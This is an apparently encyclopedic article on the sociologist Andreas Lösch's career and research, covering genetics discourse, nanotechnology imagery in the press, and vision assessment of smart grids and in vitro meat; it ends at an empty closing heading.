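# Andreas Lösch: career and work on the sociology of technology futures

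## Education, posts and the early books on genetics

Andreas Lösch is a German sociologist of knowledge, science and technology. He heads the research group "Socio-Technical Futures and Policies" at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), and studies how ideas about future technology affect the present. Even an idea that turns out entirely wrong can lead a ministry to fund one line of research over another, or give engineers and officials something to discuss. Lösch calls these ideas socio-technical futures, meaning any present-day idea of a future in which technology and society change together, whether it takes the form of a vision, a scenario or a prototype. His first two books, from 1998 and 2001, are about eugenics, human genetics and bioethics, and already contain a good part of his later approach to these futures.

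### Technology assessment and ITAS

Technology assessment (TA) is research that examines the possible consequences of technologies in order to advise politics and the public. As ITAS explains in *What is technology assessment?*, its practitioners try to identify the opportunities and risks of a technology before they take effect. They study how people and technology interact, because the consequences also depend on the people who develop and use it. The work is also openly normative, and ITAS wants technology to develop in line with values such as democracy and sustainability. Sources differ somewhat on whether TA is an academic discipline. ITAS thinks it is gradually becoming one, with its own degree programmes. The ethics centre DRZE, in *Technology assessment*, describes it as an interdisciplinary practice that starts from practical problems and has three main uses: advising parliaments,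 ministries and international bodies, running public dialogues, and helping to design technology.

ITAS has existed under its present name since 1995. It grew out of a department for applied systems analysis in Karlsruhe and traces its origins to a study group that Helmut Krauch set up in Heidelberg in 1958. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who matters a good deal for Lösch's later work, became its head in 1999. KIT was formed in 2009, when the Karlsruhe research centre merged with the city's university. ITAS also runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, as its predecessor did from 1990, so it does some of its research directly for parliament.

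Vision assessment, Lösch's specialty, is the branch of TA that analyses and evaluates visions and, in later versions, helps to change them. A vision here is a socio-technical future that presents a certain change as possible and desirable. In *Wie nimmt das ITAS Zukunft in den Blick?* (2020), a chapter on how ITAS looks at the future, Lösch traces the approach to the early 2000s, when the Bundestag office had to assess nanotechnology. Because there were many promises but very little technology to assess yet, Grunwald called for a way of examining the promises themselves. German sociologists had already studied *Leitbilder*, the guiding images that company departments, for instance, use to coordinate their plans. But most of this research reconstructed the influence of such images in the past, and the nanotechnology visions were far too vague to guide anybody in that way.

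Vision assessors also rely on a distinction that Lösch takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A "present future" is an idea of the future that people hold now, while a "future present" is the state of affairs that will actually arrive. Nobody can study a future present in advance, so vision assessors ask how present futures shape what people say and do today instead of trying to forecast.

### Degrees and posts

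Lösch studied sociology, history and philosophy in Freiburg and Berlin from 1987 to 1995 and finished with a *Diplom* in sociology, a German degree roughly equal to a master's. A fellowship from the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade unions, supported the doctoral work from 1997 to 2000. (Lösch is now one of the foundation's local delegates.)

The sources disagree about which university awarded Lösch's doctorate in 2000. ITAS's staff page, *PD Dr. Andreas Lösch*, lists the Freie Universität Berlin. The bookseller Schweitzer's record of *Genomprojekt und Moderne* (2001), the published version of the thesis, lists the Humboldt University. The staff page is more likely to be right because it comes from Lösch's employer, but either source could be wrong.

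After the doctorate, Lösch taught as a visiting lecturer in Innsbruck, Paderborn and Freiburg, and in 2001 moved to the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt. Lösch spent the first two years there as a postdoctoral fellow in "Technology and Society", a research training group funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). From 2003 to 2007 Lösch was a research assistant and project leader in the sociology department and in the university's centre for interdisciplinary studies of technology, including its "nano office". A senior fellowship from the DFG followed from 2008 to 2010, divided between Darmstadt and the science studies programme at the University of Basel.

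Lösch completed the habilitation at Darmstadt in 2010 with a thesis on nanotechnology. The habilitation is the German qualification for a professorship and requires a second major piece of research after the doctorate, which a faculty examines. The "PD" in front of Lösch's name is short for *Privatdozent*, someone who has the habilitation and the right to teach at a university but does not hold a professor's chair there. ITAS translates the title as "private lecturer", which is a little misleading, since the teaching takes place at an ordinary public university. Lösch held this position at Darmstadt until 2018 and now holds it in KIT's Faculty of Humanities and Social Sciences.

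Lösch spent another year in mixed posts, as a visiting professor of sociology and political science at Darmstadt's University of Applied Sciences and as a project manager in Basel. In 2011 he joined ITAS as a senior researcher, and he has worked there since. From 2014 he led a project there on visions and what people do with them. In June 2018 he became co-head, with Bettina-Johanna Krings, of the research area "Knowledge society and knowledge policy". According to ITAS (2018), the area had about 20 researchers, who worked on topics such as long-term governance, the demands that policymakers place on their advisers, and digitalisation in work and care.

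The headship ended in 2019, and the present research group, "Socio-Technical Futures and Policies", began around then or later. ITAS gives no founding date on the staff page or in its description of the group. *New deputy heads for the institute* (2021) mentions two other research groups of this kind, so the institute had such groups by March 2021. This one may have started around 2020, but that is a guess from the surrounding dates.

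### From racial hygiene to human genetics

Both genetics books are by the ITAS sociologist, though they predate ITAS's selection of his publications, which goes back only to 2006. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's entry *Andreas Lösch* lists them under the same person as the later study of nanotechnology. EconBiz's *Andreas Lösch*, which draws on German National Library data, identifies that person as the ITAS sociologist with the Darmstadt habilitation. The author's note in the 2001 book is consistent with this, as it describes him as a lecturer at Freiburg's institute of sociology.

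Lösch's main tool in these books is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of discourse, an ordered way of speaking and writing that defines what counts as knowledge on a subject. A discourse on heredity, for example, determines who may speak as an expert, which questions make sense, and which people are discussed as cases.

*Tod des Menschen / Macht zum Leben* ("Death of man / power to life", 1998) is a 138-page book about why biotechnology seems to advance under its own momentum. Jochen Baumann gives a fairly full account of the argument in *Kritik der politischen Anatomie* (1999), a review for the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*. Lösch explains this apparent momentum historically, tracing the connection between knowledge and power from racial hygiene to modern human genetics. Racial hygiene was a late nineteenth-century movement that wanted to improve a population's heredity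 by controlling who had children.

Lösch argues that sorting people by the supposed value of their lives is a basic feature of the modern sciences of man, because those sciences enter politics as knowledge for managing a population. He rejects the familiar history in which eugenics was bad science that politicians, above all the Nazis, exploited and that genetics has since left behind. In his account, National Socialism looks like an extreme variant of a society that governs through norms. The way power is exercised over the body changed over the century. In the nineteenth century, power acted on the body from outside, by disciplining people and making them productive. Genetics makes it possible to act on the body from inside, through the genes. The matching technique is normalisation, in which experts define a normal state and people measure themselves against it.

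The "death of man" in the title is Foucault's phrase for the end of "man" as the figure on which the human sciences rest, a subject who speaks and can be defined. Baumann expected free association from such a title but found this the strongest argument in the book. The argument is that if the genetic code is the real language, the person who carries it has nothing to add. Baumann quotes the line "where the genes speak, the woman has to be silent", which refers to pregnancy counselling, where the pregnant woman becomes the environment of the embryo's genome.

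A thesis of continuity this strong has to account for the large difference between forced sterilisation and an appointment with a genetic counsellor. The book has a partial answer, at least as Baumann presents it. People may choose whether to take up the offer of genetic prevention, though a sensible person is supposed to, but they cannot choose which genes count as normal and which as pathological. On this account, the compulsion now lies in the norm rather than in the procedure. That seems right, but it barely addresses how much worse the older compulsion was.

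Baumann welcomed Lösch's analysis of how power works on bodies as a supplement to the critique of political economy, the Marxist analysis of ownership and profit, and even as a partial replacement for it. His own objection was that Lösch never explains how the two fit together. He worried that critics would replace one kind of idealism with another, tracing every evil to discourse instead of to the economic form of value, and would have no better idea of how to abolish any of it. He credited Lösch with bringing in the patenting of genetic findings, but wanted a worked-out political economy of biotechnology, which the book only hints at.

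Baumann also thought Lösch was wrong to say that biotechnology was replacing the state's older techniques for steering society. He argued that biotechnology is itself such a technique when it takes effect in society, and he predicted that politicians and health insurers would one day prescribe gene therapy. One can accept his argument without the prediction, since public institutions in Germany do much of the work of paying for the counselling, writing the rules for it and training the counsellors.

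### The genome project and bioethics

In his second book, *Genomprojekt und Moderne* ("Genome project and modernity"), Lösch examines how norms get from the laboratory to the person. Over almost 400 pages, he combines Foucault's discourse analysis with science and technology studies (STS), the social-science study of how people make and use science and technology. Mike Schäfer (2004) reviewed the book at length in *Andreas Lösch (2001). Genomprojekt und Moderne*, for an online journal of qualitative research. The book's title borrows from the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence all human DNA, but Lösch uses the name more broadly, for the sequencing of animals as model organisms and ultimately for biotechnology as a project of the modern age.

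Lösch wanted a standpoint outside the existing camps, so that he could analyse the critics of genetic engineering, the bioethicists and the scientists who claimed objectivity. He then follows genetic knowledge through a series of translations, beginning with the science. The idea that one can "read" the genome is a metaphor that somebody had to introduce before it became common, and the word "gene" has referred to different things at different times. When doctors turn a genetic result into medical information, its meaning shifts again and some of it is lost. So the objectivity that the result has when it reaches a patient was not inevitable.

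The next step in the argument, and the most distinctive part of the book, concerns bioethics. Lösch gives bioethicists a productive role, as privileged go-betweens who couple a biological "is" to an ethical "ought", rather than only judging what is permissible once the facts are in. On this reading, a commission that debates how people should handle a genetic risk also helps to establish the risk as something they have to handle. Baumann had opened his review of the first book by declaring that ethical debate had no effect at all on the development of biotechnology. The second book suggests that such debate can affect the norms that reach patients, even if it doesn't change the pace of research.

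Those norms enter genetic counselling. Lösch argues that counsellor and client produce genetic information together, decide what counts as a risk and work out how a reasonable person would act on it. To that extent he sees the consulting room as part of the laboratory, not just a place where counsellors pass on knowledge that scientists have created. People learn there to manage their own genetic risks. Lösch thinks this goes beyond what Foucault described as biopolitics, the state's regulation of a population's life and health, because individuals now regulate themselves. In his account, they come to see themselves as a resource and adapt body and mind to outside demands with no end point in view, whereas people who warn of a "eugenics from below" believe the aim is a perfect human being.

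Schäfer found all this original, inspiring and coherent, but thought the evidence for it too thin. Lösch drew more or less unsystematically on sources that were mostly texts and mostly in German. Some had little standing, such as the first draft of a European Union programme on "predictive medicine", which the EU later discarded. To see where scientists settled what the genome meant, one would have to look to the American project, the Human Genome Organisation and Craig Venter's company Celera rather than to the European genome project, which was also not the largest part of the worldwide effort. Schäfer also found no clear definition of bioethics, and asked where bioethicists who see themselves as critics of the technology fit. He concluded that the diagnosis of society remains hypothetical in places.

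The criticism applies to some parts of the book more than others. German sources are a poor basis for claims about who held authority in genomics, but a reasonable one for claims about counselling in Germany. The kind of document Lösch used is a harder problem. According to the publisher's description, he analysed EU research programmes, recommendations for technology assessment, bioethical conventions and models of genetic counselling. Such texts are good evidence of how their writers wanted people to behave, but finding out whether clients regulated themselves accordingly would require talking to clients.

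### From genetics to technology futures

Lösch kept using discourse analysis after he stopped working on genetics. The title of his 2014 nanotechnology study translates as "the discursive construction of a technoscience", and the title of a 2016 article on intelligent electricity networks again uses Foucault's vocabulary, with the phrase "power/knowledge apparatuses". He also kept asking how knowledge gains power over people's decisions, but he now asked it about ideas of the future. People invest and legislate with some picture of the society of 2050 in mind, although they can't test that picture as a geneticist can test a claim about a gene.

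Lösch's 2001 analysis covered recommendations for technology assessment (TA), and ten years later he joined an institute that writes them. His work on TA projects led him to conclude that analysing the ideas in documents is not enough to find out what effects visions have, a point that also bears on his early books. He wrote in the 2020 chapter that he and his colleagues had turned to interviews, observation and action research (in which researchers take part in the change they study) alongside the texts.

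## Nanotechnology: images of the future as means of communication

Lösch's first large study of technology futures still relied on documents. It began with the observation that, from the mid-1990s to 2004, German magazines and newspapers kept illustrating articles on nanotechnology with nearly identical pictures of tiny robots and submarines in the human bloodstream. Nanotechnology is the design of materials and devices with at least one dimension below about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The pictures had little to do with the research itself. Researchers working on medicine were mostly developing particles that could carry a drug to a tumour, and the submarine came from science fiction such as the 1966 film *Fantastic Voyage*.

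Other scholars, including Grunwald, had concluded that these visions had no function in the research itself. They also thought the visions were a poor way to explain the field, because they were so far from current work and had mixed effects on the public. Lösch didn't dispute that the robots were fanciful. But editors had used the same pictures for years, and he suspected the pictures had effects that people miss when they ask whether a picture is accurate. In *Visionäre Bilder und die Konstitution der Zukunft der Nanotechnologie* (2010), a chapter on visionary images and nanotechnology's future, he argues that the pictures served as means of communication. People with scientific, commercial and journalistic interests could all refer to the same picture without agreeing on what it meant.

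### Two pictures and 83 documents

Lösch ran the project at Darmstadt with DFG funding. He looked mainly at German-language publications, such as *Der Spiegel*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) and *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. He counted a document as relevant if it presented current nanotechnology research, above all in medicine, alongside visions of nanomachines. Of the 83 relevant documents, 45 contained one of the two pictures he studied or one of two very similar ones. These pictures appeared in 17 of the 35 documents from science magazines and journals, 7 of the 10 from the business press, and 21 of the 38 from general newspapers and weeklies. Spot checks in English-language publications turned up no significant differences.

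The English computer artist Julian Baum made the first picture in the late 1980s. It shows a grey metal craft floating through a tube towards a swarm of red discs, which the viewer recognises as blood cells. The craft has what look like radio antennas, parts of an industrial vacuum cleaner and the bucket wheels of an open-cast mine, and is digging deposits off the artery wall. The second picture is a montage of the inside of an artery and a miniature submarine, a prototype that the German company microTec built mostly for advertising and exhibited at Expo 2000 in Hanover.

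Lösch then sorted what the texts said about the pictures. He kept Foucault's concept of discourse from the genetics books, but separated the discourses with a scheme from Luhmann, who held that each subsystem of society works with its own yes-or-no distinction. Statements belong to scientific discourse if they concern truth, which here meant whether anyone could build the machine. They belong to economic discourse if they concern payment, which here meant whether the machine would sell, and to mass-media discourse if they concern whether it was news. Because Lösch classified statements rather than publications, one *Spiegel* article can contain all three discourses.

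### One submarine, four captions

The same pictures were interpreted differently over time, as the captions to the submarine image show. In April 2000, *Der Spiegel* captioned it "the photo shows the prototype of a mini-submarine in an artery". This was the end of what Lösch calls the start-up period, when governments were setting up funding programmes and industry had high hopes. The magazine reported that reality was catching up with science fiction. The submarine still lacked a motor and a way to navigate, but researchers were working on tiny propellers driven by ATPase, an enzyme that generates energy in many microbes. The image was therefore interpreted scientifically as a device that someone would eventually build. As news, the submarine continued the old story of machines getting smaller, but it also depended on the new idea of designing devices from single molecules and atoms.

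By November 2000 the FAZ's caption was "Journey into the future: submarine in the artery". Technology shares had crashed and the industrial breakthroughs were late. The paper had also printed Bill Joy's pessimistic essay "Why the future doesn't need us", which set off a debate about whether such visions were hurting nanotechnology's reputation. Writers concerned with the market now treated the picture as a nuisance, complaining that speculation was driving share prices and distracting investors from modest, saleable products like dirt-repellent toilets and scratch-resistant car paint. Carsten Knop wrote in the FAZ that the first commercial successes in pharmacy came from making ingredients smaller, which was not nanotechnology in the strict sense. Only nature, he wrote, could build complex machines at this scale, such as viruses and proteins. In December 2001 *Der Spiegel* called the submarine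 a "model" and expected decades to pass before anything like it existed, if it ever did.

In January 2003 Knop used the picture again, in an article about companies doing well with nanoparticles. The caption was "Science fiction: a mini-robot travels through blood vessels". Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), with its swarms of murderous nanorobots, had annoyed many scientists. The physicist Wolfgang Heckl nevertheless saw some value in the nanobot as a way into public discussion. In this third period the submarine was both fiction and a convenient metaphor for delivering drugs with specially designed particles.

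Lösch argues that each of these readings helped to provoke the next. When business writers complained that the visions were putting off investors, scientists shifted from presenting them as things they would build to calling them metaphors. This allowed business writers to use the submarine to represent nanoparticle products, which they had earlier dismissed as modest improvements but now promoted as forerunners of radical innovation. Journalists then began to describe the same particles as new molecular construction, although they had recently classed them as old-fashioned miniaturisation. Much of the research was the same throughout. For example, articles from all three periods mention the biologist Andreas Jordan's work in Berlin, which uses heated iron-oxide particles against tumours.

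### Connecting people who don't agree

In Luhmann's theory, science, the economy and the mass media can't pass finished meanings to each other. A claim made in one reaches the others only as an irritation, to which they respond in their own terms. A medium makes this easier because its elements are only loosely linked, and each side can tighten the links in its own way. The submarine picture loosely links blood cells, a vessel, a medical procedure and a film. On this view, the picture is useful because it is vague enough for a physicist to turn it into a question about propulsion and for an investor to turn it into a question about products, without either having to accept the other's version.

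Researchers could use the picture even while rejecting it. In a 2001 article for cancer specialists, Jordan printed a picture of a very similar nanorobot to make clear that his own research was realistic and unrelated to such fantasies. Lösch thinks the contrast still made the research look better, because it associated particle therapy with something that had unlimited prospects.

In *Means of Communicating Innovations* (2006), Lösch proposed rebuilding vision assessment on systems theory, to study what a vision makes possible in communication, whoever started it. Practitioners mostly worked with models of actors, asking who promotes a vision and what they want from it. This is sensible for a company's product plan, but the nanorobots matched neither current research nor, in any clear way, the strategies of the people involved. An analyst who follows the actors will therefore find very little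 and may conclude that the vision has no effect. For example, microTec's wish for publicity doesn't explain why a business reporter would use its submarine to complain about share prices.

This seems a good argument for studying communication as well as actors, but a weaker one for setting actors aside. The 2010 chapter does not discuss the intentions of the people who made the pictures, or the picture editors, who had to choose the submarine image before anyone could interpret it.

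### Back from the far future

From 2004 the nanomachines disappeared from the German press. Lösch, by then partly in Basel, examined this change in "Visual Dynamics", a chapter in *Governing Future Technologies* (2010), edited by Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues. He followed the documents to 2006 and added a fourth period, which he calls defuturisation, Luhmann's term for describing the future in a way that leaves fewer possibilities open. The new pictures showed examination rooms, scanners and household goods, and articles discussed the market value of existing products.

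Lösch attributes this to economic expectations. It is much easier to estimate the market for a better version of an existing product than for a revolutionary one, and politicians also prefer results before the next election. The business complaint of 2000 was the first sign of this thinking, which by 2004 had shaped how everyone else discussed the subject. Scientists no longer had to separate the feasible from the fictional, because nearly everything under discussion was already on sale or in trials.

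His best evidence comes from brochures that Germany's federal research ministry published in 2004. They reproduced pictures from a Siemens magazine, *Pictures of the Future*. The company's planners had made these pictures to look for business opportunities, projecting current products forward and then working back from the imagined future to see which problems they would have to solve. In the brochures, the text beside these pictures moves between present and future so freely that the writers had to add "already exists" after toothpaste and moisturiser. The ministry also wanted to bring "objectivity" to a partly critical public debate. Lösch replied that this came too late, because the debate had already moved on to calculable markets and measurable hazards, and that the brochures offered economic calculation rather than scientific objectivity.

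The Siemens pictures show a planning tool being used in public communication. It is harder to say whether economic talk caused the wider change. As Lösch himself points out, there were more products to photograph by 2004, so editors might have chosen pictures of bathroom products even if nobody had complained about the submarine images.

### Risk, regulation and the 2014 book

The debate about nanotechnology's dangers changed in the same way. Around 2002 people argued about Crichton's swarms, and a few years later about whether nanoparticles were toxic. Lösch, Gammel and Nordmann studied how regulation could accompany such a technology while it was still developing, in a project that the research ministry supported at Darmstadt's nano office. They also edited *Jenseits von Regulierung* ("Beyond regulation", 2009), a volume on the political handling of nanotechnology. Their own chapter is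 nearly 80 pages long and is probably a version of the project's final report, since the two titles end in the same words.

Lösch was interested in voluntary codes, such as the European Commission's 2008 code of conduct for nanotechnology research, which was supposed to get industry to regulate itself. At the end of "Visual Dynamics" he suggests that defuturisation helps to produce "governable" companies. That makes sense, because it is easier to write a code of conduct for makers of sun cream than for makers of nanorobots. The suggestion also recalls his account of genetic counselling, where patients learned to manage their own risks.

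He developed the theme of self-regulation in a 2012 chapter for a volume that Janich and Nordmann co-edited. The chapter's title translates as "Risk as a medium for communicating non-knowledge". The word "medium" suggests that risk, like the image of the submarine, gives people with different concerns a common subject. A manufacturer, an insurer and a toxicologist can all discuss the "risk" of a particle whose effects none of them knows, though one may be thinking of liability and another of the next experiment.

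Lösch's 252-page book on nanotechnology followed in 2014. The German National Library lists it as *Die diskursive Konstruktion technologischer Wirklichkeit*, while booksellers list it under the same ISBN as *Die diskursive Konstruktion einer Technowissenschaft*. In it, Lösch brings together the visions, pictures, expectations of risk and new forms of governance, and asks what allowed a field like nanotechnology to form and change.

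Lösch uses "nanotechnology" in the singular to mean something that laboratories, funding programmes and public expectations produce together. Otherwise it would be hard to say what computer chips, cosmetics and drug carriers have in common. As an example of how loosely the label can be used, he cites "Magic Nano", a product that contained no nanoparticles.

The book is probably the published version of Lösch's 2010 habilitation thesis. Both are about nanotechnology, and German academics usually publish their theses. But the library's entry has no note identifying the book as a thesis, and Lösch may have rewritten the text considerably in the four years before the book came out.

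### Influence or popularity?

A picture can appear in many places because it is easy to get. In *Powered by imagination*, Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham examined the pictures of nanorobots offered by the Science Photo Library in London, the world's largest supplier of science pictures. In August 2006 the library had 363 pictures on nanotechnology, of which 128 showed nanorobots. Nerlich obtained sales figures for four. Two had sold twice each, but a Baum picture of a nanorobot in a blood vessel, probably the one Lösch studied, had sold 72 times. The "nanolouse", a translucent machine gripping a blood cell, had sold 108 times.

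Nerlich thinks that writers and broadcasters turn to this supplier almost automatically. The BBC once used the nanolouse to illustrate an interview with the physicist Don Eigler, although Eigler had made famous pictures of real atoms. Both of Lösch's pictures are credited to the same photo agency, Focus. The persistence that puzzled him may simply be due to picture desks going back to the same catalogue.

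This doesn't undermine his main argument, which depends on what people wrote about the pictures. But the evidence for a chain of reactions is weaker than the evidence that the readings changed. The share crash, Joy's essay, *Prey* and the arrival of real products could each have changed what people wrote about nanotechnology, even without the submarine pictures. One could check this by comparing the 45 illustrated documents with the 38 relevant ones that had no such picture, but Lösch doesn't report that comparison. If opinions on nanoparticles shifted in the same way in both groups, the pictures probably only accompanied the change. He does report that specialist journals referred to the pictures in similar ways but showed no clear change over time, which he attributes partly to slow publication. It could also mean that the shift in "scientific discourse" was mostly a shift in how the press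 presented science.

British newspapers seem never to have used Baum's picture, although it sold best in 2001, in the middle of Lösch's second period. They preferred the nanolouse and kept using it after 2004. *The Independent* bought it again in September 2007, and in January 2008 the BBC was still illustrating nanotechnology with a worm-like nanobot. Defuturisation may have been limited to Germany, or at least slower elsewhere.

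Nerlich's view of the usefulness of fanciful pictures, though, is close to Lösch's. She argues that whether images of nanobots are truthful is the wrong question, since their meaning lies in their use, but she worries that they mislead viewers into thinking nanomedicine will arrive soon. Imaging starts from data, but at this scale it cannot be clearly separated from imagining. Instruments that map atoms do not record colour, so scientists add it, and Eigler compared the work to landscape photography.

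Scientists also used the nanolouse to present their work in talks on drug delivery. Early on, a text usually explained what the machine was supposed to be doing. Later users left the explanation out because the picture had come to stand for the future of nanomedicine. This resembles the change from photograph to metaphor that Lösch found in the captions.

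## Visions as practices: smart grids and in vitro meat

After the nanorobot study, Lösch wanted vision assessors to look beyond what a vision promises. He pursued this aim in the ITAS project he led from 2014, which put him in mild disagreement with Grunwald, the head of his institute.

Grunwald's vision assessors mainly studied public and political debates. He later developed vision assessment into hermeneutic TA, which interprets the meanings that visions give to a technology. Grunwald (2017) argues in *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* that new fields of science and technology get their social and ethical meaning mainly from ideas of the future, and that people then debate this meaning.

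Lösch's colleague Arianna Ferrari was studying in vitro meat at ITAS at the time. In *How Smart Grid Meets In Vitro Meat*, Ferrari and Lösch (2017) objected that vision assessors mostly looked at the content of visions and asked whether they were feasible and desirable. They wanted to know what effects visions have in trials, laboratories and negotiations while the outcome is still unknown. They accepted Grunwald's view that ideas of the future are not forecasts, and wanted to broaden his method rather than replace it. An assessor can interpret a vision largely from texts, but Ferrari and Lösch also needed evidence of how people use it in their work.

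### Change that isn't finished yet

Sociologists had studied visions in innovation for decades, but mostly by looking back. Ferrari and Lösch's main example is the French sociologist Michel Callon's model of "translation". In this model, a vision can steer an innovation only if it gets through several steps, in which its promoters define a problem, interest others in it, give them roles and mobilise them. A researcher can reconstruct these steps once the network of people and things is stable. Research on cycles of hype and disappointment also looks back in this way.

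TA practitioners have to advise a ministry long before anyone knows which visions will succeed, when there may only be a few inventions, some promises and a group of interested people. Ferrari and Lösch therefore identify important visions by looking for changes that are already visible in what people know and how they work together.

This is a good reason not to wait for the outcome, but studies of the past can still help an assessor decide what to look for. Ferrari and Lösch rely on such studies too. They acknowledge that other researchers had already described the functions they list for visions, and say their own contribution is to combine them.

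Ferrari and Lösch also reject the idea that a few visionaries steer a technology. The historian Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneering" for the work of creating and spreading visions, such as that of the nanotechnology promoter Eric Drexler and his circle. Ferrari and Lösch use it for a collective process that no single group controls.

### The four functions

A socio-epistemic practice is an activity that produces new knowledge and new social arrangements at the same time. An example would be a trial in which engineers learn how households react to changing electricity prices, while the households take on a new role towards their supplier. Ferrari and Lösch call the visions themselves practices, which is confusing because practices are things people do. Lösch's later chapter, *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken*, is clearer because it mostly refers to visions *in* such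 practices.

Ferrari and Lösch name four functions of visions. One is to serve as an interface between present and future, which lets people see present things as possible parts of a different system. For example, an engineer with a digital electricity grid in mind can see a cold store as a way to store surplus wind power. Another function is to serve as a medium of communication, as the nanorobot pictures did.

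The vision can give groups with different concerns a common reference point for coordinating their work when they start to act. Lösch took this idea from the German research on *Leitbilder*, but he doesn't think anyone can steer an innovation this way. He notes in the later chapter that such attempts have had hardly any demonstrable success.

The remaining function is normative force. Supporters present the vision as the best solution to an urgent problem, which motivates people to take part and tends to exclude other solutions. It also puts pressure on opponents to justify their refusal. Some respond with a vision of their own, and others go along without being convinced.

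### Customers as co-experimenters

In a conventional grid, electricity flows from large power stations to consumers. In a smart grid, electricity and data would flow in both directions, and software would shift some demand to times of plentiful sun or wind. Engineers had worked on the idea since the 1990s. It became more important in German politics after 2011, when the government decided to phase out nuclear power and rely far more on renewable energy. Many scattered, weather-dependent generators would have to replace a few controllable plants, which raised fears of losing control over the supply. The government presented the smart grid as part of the solution.

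The evidence came from research that Lösch and Schneider had already used in *Transforming power/knowledge apparatuses* (2016). It consisted of policy documents from 2007 to 2014 (mainly German, but also American), scientific texts on smart-grid technology from 1997 to 2014, and interviews with experts in 2013. The experts worked for power suppliers, technology companies, research institutions, and associations representing local utilities, industry, environmentalists and consumers.

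Many smart-grid field trials were under way in these years. One of the best known was E-Energy, a federally funded programme that ran from 2007 to 2013 in six German regions, with a different design in each. Some trials put smart meters in private homes or used electric cars to store power, while others did not. The experts said the main difficulty was connecting old, new and not yet existing parts of the system. The old parts included the big suppliers and people's consumption habits. The new parts included renewable energy and households that both produce and use electricity. The business models and rules for a smart grid did not exist yet. According to Ferrari and Lösch, the vision supplied hypotheses about how all this might fit together, and the trials tested them.

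Their main example is a research manager at one of Germany's four big energy suppliers. He said that his company basically had the technical components, but that limited profitability and the lack of a legal framework had held back the trial. His first surprise was "how difficult it was to make customers participate". The company had to explain over and over why it wanted them in the trial, and even business customers still hadn't understood. Customers had no notion of being flexible about when they used electricity. But those who took part were active and showed they could be flexible.

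The test of a technical vision had thus exposed gaps in the law, the market and people's everyday habits. Ferrari and Lösch conclude that customers had to become co-experimenters, who change their own behaviour to help find out whether the system works. The supplier's manager still spoke as the one who knew where things were going, but his company, which had previously only had to supply its customers, now had to persuade them.

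Ferrari and Lösch see the vision's normative force in the demand that everyone stay flexible and keep experimenting. They go further and say that the trials produced "almost unquestionable evidence" for the smart grid as a solution. This is hard to reconcile with a manager's report that it wasn't profitable. A more plausible reading of the interview is that people treated the setbacks as reasons to change the customers, the laws and the business models rather than to doubt the smart grid. That would be a strong normative effect even if the trials had proved nothing.

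The manager is also only one source, and he speaks for the company. The consumer association was the closest the interviewers came to the households. Some customers who declined may have understood the idea and not wanted it.

### Meat without the animal

In vitro meat differs because there was no existing system to experiment on. Researchers grow this meat from muscle cells taken from a living animal, and in 2017 nobody could mass-produce it. Ferrari and Lösch therefore studied mainly what its promoters said and whom they brought together.

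In 2008 the animal rights organisation PETA offered a million dollars for the first commercially viable in vitro chicken, but nobody had met the conditions by the 2012 deadline. In August 2013 the physiologist Mark Post presented a burger made from cattle stem cells in London, with backing from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. A film shown at the event praised meat as important in human evolution, described the environmental damage from meat production, and presented in vitro meat as a way to keep eating meat without killing animals. Both people who condemn eating meat and people who enjoy it could support this project. The film may have made this alliance easier to explain, but it can't have created it, since PETA had joined five years earlier.

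Exclusion is easier to see in the case of in vitro meat than in that of smart grids. Post called vegetarianism the most sustainable option but not a realistic one, and said that the number of vegetarians had not grown in 35 years, although newer statistics showed growth. Promoters kept showing charts from a favourable 2011 environmental assessment after later studies had found much smaller advantages. They seldom mentioned that producers still grew the cells in foetal calf serum. Ferrari and Lösch avoid the promoters' term "cultured meat" because they think it makes the product sound too good.

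### Power and responsibility

Christoph Schneider worked with Lösch at ITAS on the project about visions. In their 2016 article, the two interpreted the smart-grid interviews using Foucault's concept of an apparatus, a network of institutions, technologies, laws and ways of speaking through which knowledge and power support each other. They argued that a decentralised grid under digital control would require a new distribution of power and roles as well as new equipment. Rohde and Hielscher (2021) took up this point but also noted that smart grids lack a shared vision and a common definition. This fits the idea of a vision as a medium that people interpret differently better than the idea of a vision as a common reference point.

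Lösch analysed the same interviews as an apparatus in 2016 and as a socio-epistemic practice in 2017, which suggests that the material did not require either concept. The earlier reading draws attention to who gains control, and the later one to what people learn from the trials.

Lösch, Schneider and Heil (2017), in *Responsibilization through visions*, asked whom a vision makes responsible, whereas Grunwald had asked who is responsible for a vision. For example, if the smart grid needs flexible customers, someone has to inform them, and in the manager's account this task falls to the energy suppliers. The three authors call this re-forming responsibilities, because the suppliers and customers already had duties towards each other.

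Their other cases are FabLabs, which are open workshops with digital fabrication tools, and public debates on Big Data. They argue that people in FabLabs invent responsibilities because the workshops are a new kind of organisation. In the Big Data debates, they see visions as creating irresponsibility. Lösch and Schneider returned to FabLabs in 2019. The workshops share a vision of openness, but its interplay with particular machines and people has produced very different organisations. The three authors acknowledge that their approach has no ethical criteria for judging whether a distribution of responsibility is good. A ministry could use it to see that a plan puts new duties on households, but would need another argument to decide whether that is fair.

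### Does the vision make the difference?

Ferrari and Lösch decline to define a vision in advance, because they think one can tell what a vision is only from its functions. This keeps researchers open to unexpected cases, but it makes the concept hard to test. If anything with the four functions counts as a vision, then visions have these functions by definition. Lösch's later chapter has a similar problem, since he writes that one can always find the four functions in effective visions. To learn something from this, one would also have to look for them in visions that had no effect.

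The two cases also cannot show that visions caused the changes. They differ in almost every respect, which helps show that the concept applies widely, but both visions had attracted money and attention, and neither case was compared with a similar project that lacked a vision. Ferrari and Lösch write that the smart-grid vision coordinated experiments without a central agency. But E-Energy was a federal programme, and public money is a very good way to get companies, researchers and towns to work together. Households might have been just as difficult to recruit for a trial of a new electricity meter unconnected to any grand vision.

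Lösch concedes part of this in the later chapter. He writes that not every innovation needs a vision, but every innovation does need elements that fulfil the four functions. A law or a grant might then fulfil some of these functions. If so, the four functions are best used as a list of things to look for in a trial or a debate. Researchers would have to investigate separately, case by case, whether the vision or the grant mattered more.

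### Technology assessors as participants

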